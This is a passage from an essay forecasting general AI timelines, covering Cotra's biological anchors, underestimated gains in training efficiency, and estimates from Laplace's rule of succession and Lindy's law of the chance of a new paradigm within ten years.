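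The price has fallen a lot since then. A reader of *Foom & Doom 1* estimated in 2025 that 3 × 10²³ operations, roughly a human lifetime's worth, cost about $200,000 and would cost about $30,000 five years later. At those prices, many university groups could afford experiments on the scale of a human upbringing. The reader saw this as a reason to take the next ten years seriously, but not enough on its own to put the chance of general AI above about 25%.

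The unadjusted figure of 10²⁴ operations was too low as a forecast for today's methods. GPT-4 used about 20 times as much in 2022 and was not a general learning system. If the largest training runs have since grown at the rate of the early 2020s, about 3.6 times a year, they passed even Cotra's adjusted figure of 10²⁷ around 2025. So either the brain does more than 10¹⁵ operations a second, or it starts with much more than a blank network does, or it uses a better algorithm. A better algorithm would be a clear case of an undiscovered method, but we cannot tell from the anchor which of the three explanations is right.

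Cotra's whole forecast combined several anchors, including one for the computation in all of evolution, and centred on the 2050s. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander finds that she came close on how fast spending would grow and chips would get cheaper. But she underestimated how much better methods would improve training efficiency, assuming 30% a year when the actual improvement was about 200%. Over six years, the first rate multiplies efficiency by about 5 and the second by 729. Correcting the numbers in a later version of the model moves its estimate to 2030.

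Her 30% came mainly from a study of programs that classify photographs, a task on which most of the easy improvements had already been made. The error shows that new methods need not arrive as one great discovery. Researchers steadily made smaller ones, faster than a careful forecaster expected. Byrnes thinks people exaggerate this progress, and that it depends on language models' heavy use of data and computing power.

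### A forecast from forty years of failure

Laplace's rule of succession turns a record of failure into a forecast. It starts by treating every possible chance of success p, from 0 to 1, as equally likely. The probability of n failures in a row is then

∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1 / (n + 1)

Dividing the probability of n + m failures by that of n failures gives the chance that the failures go on for another m years, which is (n + 1) / (n + m + 1). The chance of at least one success in those years is the rest:

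P = m / (n + m + 1)

Backpropagation became widely known in 1986. If people have looked for a brain-like way of learning for the 40 years since then without success, the rule gives a 10/51 chance, or about 20%, that they will find one in the next ten years.

But the rule treats the work of a few hundred researchers in 1986 as equal to that of a vastly larger field in 2026. A better version counts effort instead of years. If the past effort is E and the effort over the next ten years is F, the chance is roughly F / (E + F). The result depends heavily on how fast effort has grown and will keep growing:

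| Yearly growth in effort | Chance of success in the next ten years |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 5% | 42% |
| 10% | 62% |
| 20% | 84% |

At 10% growth, the next decade contains more work than the previous 40 years combined, which is why the chance is above half.

Benson-Tilsen's arguments suggest lower figures. Many researchers work on the same ideas, so doubling the number of researchers doesn't double the number of new ideas. If useful effort grows only as the square root of total effort, 10% growth in total effort is about 5% growth in useful effort, and the chance falls from 62% to 42%. The success of language models may also draw researchers away from looking for a different method. If the search for one runs at half its average past rate, the chance is about 11%. AI systems that do research would raise the chance again, by an amount that depends on whether they can judge ideas or only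 test them.

The estimate also depends on the starting date. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Alexander uses Lindy's law, which says that something is likely to last about as long again as it has already lasted. The transformer is nine years old, so he expects the next advance of that size in about nine years, with a 25% chance that it comes within three. He dates deep learning to 2010, so he expects the next advance of that size in about sixteen years, with a 25% chance that it comes within five. His formula is nearly the same as Laplace's, but he counts from the last success. Over ten years, it gives a 53% chance of another advance as large as the transformer and a 38% chance of one as large as deep learning, compared with 20% if one counts 40 years of failure.

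Alexander also thinks a new method would spread faster than the transformer did. The transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT, mostly because companies first had to build up the computing power they now have. However, his dates are for an advance of a certain size, and such an advance might supply only one of several missing ideas.

The rule would have been too pessimistic about learning from unlabelled text. In 2015, 29 years after 1986, it would have given a 3/33, or 9%, chance of a breakthrough within three years, and GPT-1 appeared in 2018. It would have given the Riemann hypothesis about 0.6% for 2026. These two surprises are not a fair test of the rule, because people remember them and forget the problems that stayed unsolved. But in both cases the search had changed in a way that counting years does not capture.

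Even if effort doesn't grow, 40 years of failure imply a 49% chance of success within the next 40. The record of failure alone therefore can't establish a barrier that lasts for several more decades. Establishing one would require separate evidence that the method is extremely hard to find, or that people are about to stop looking.
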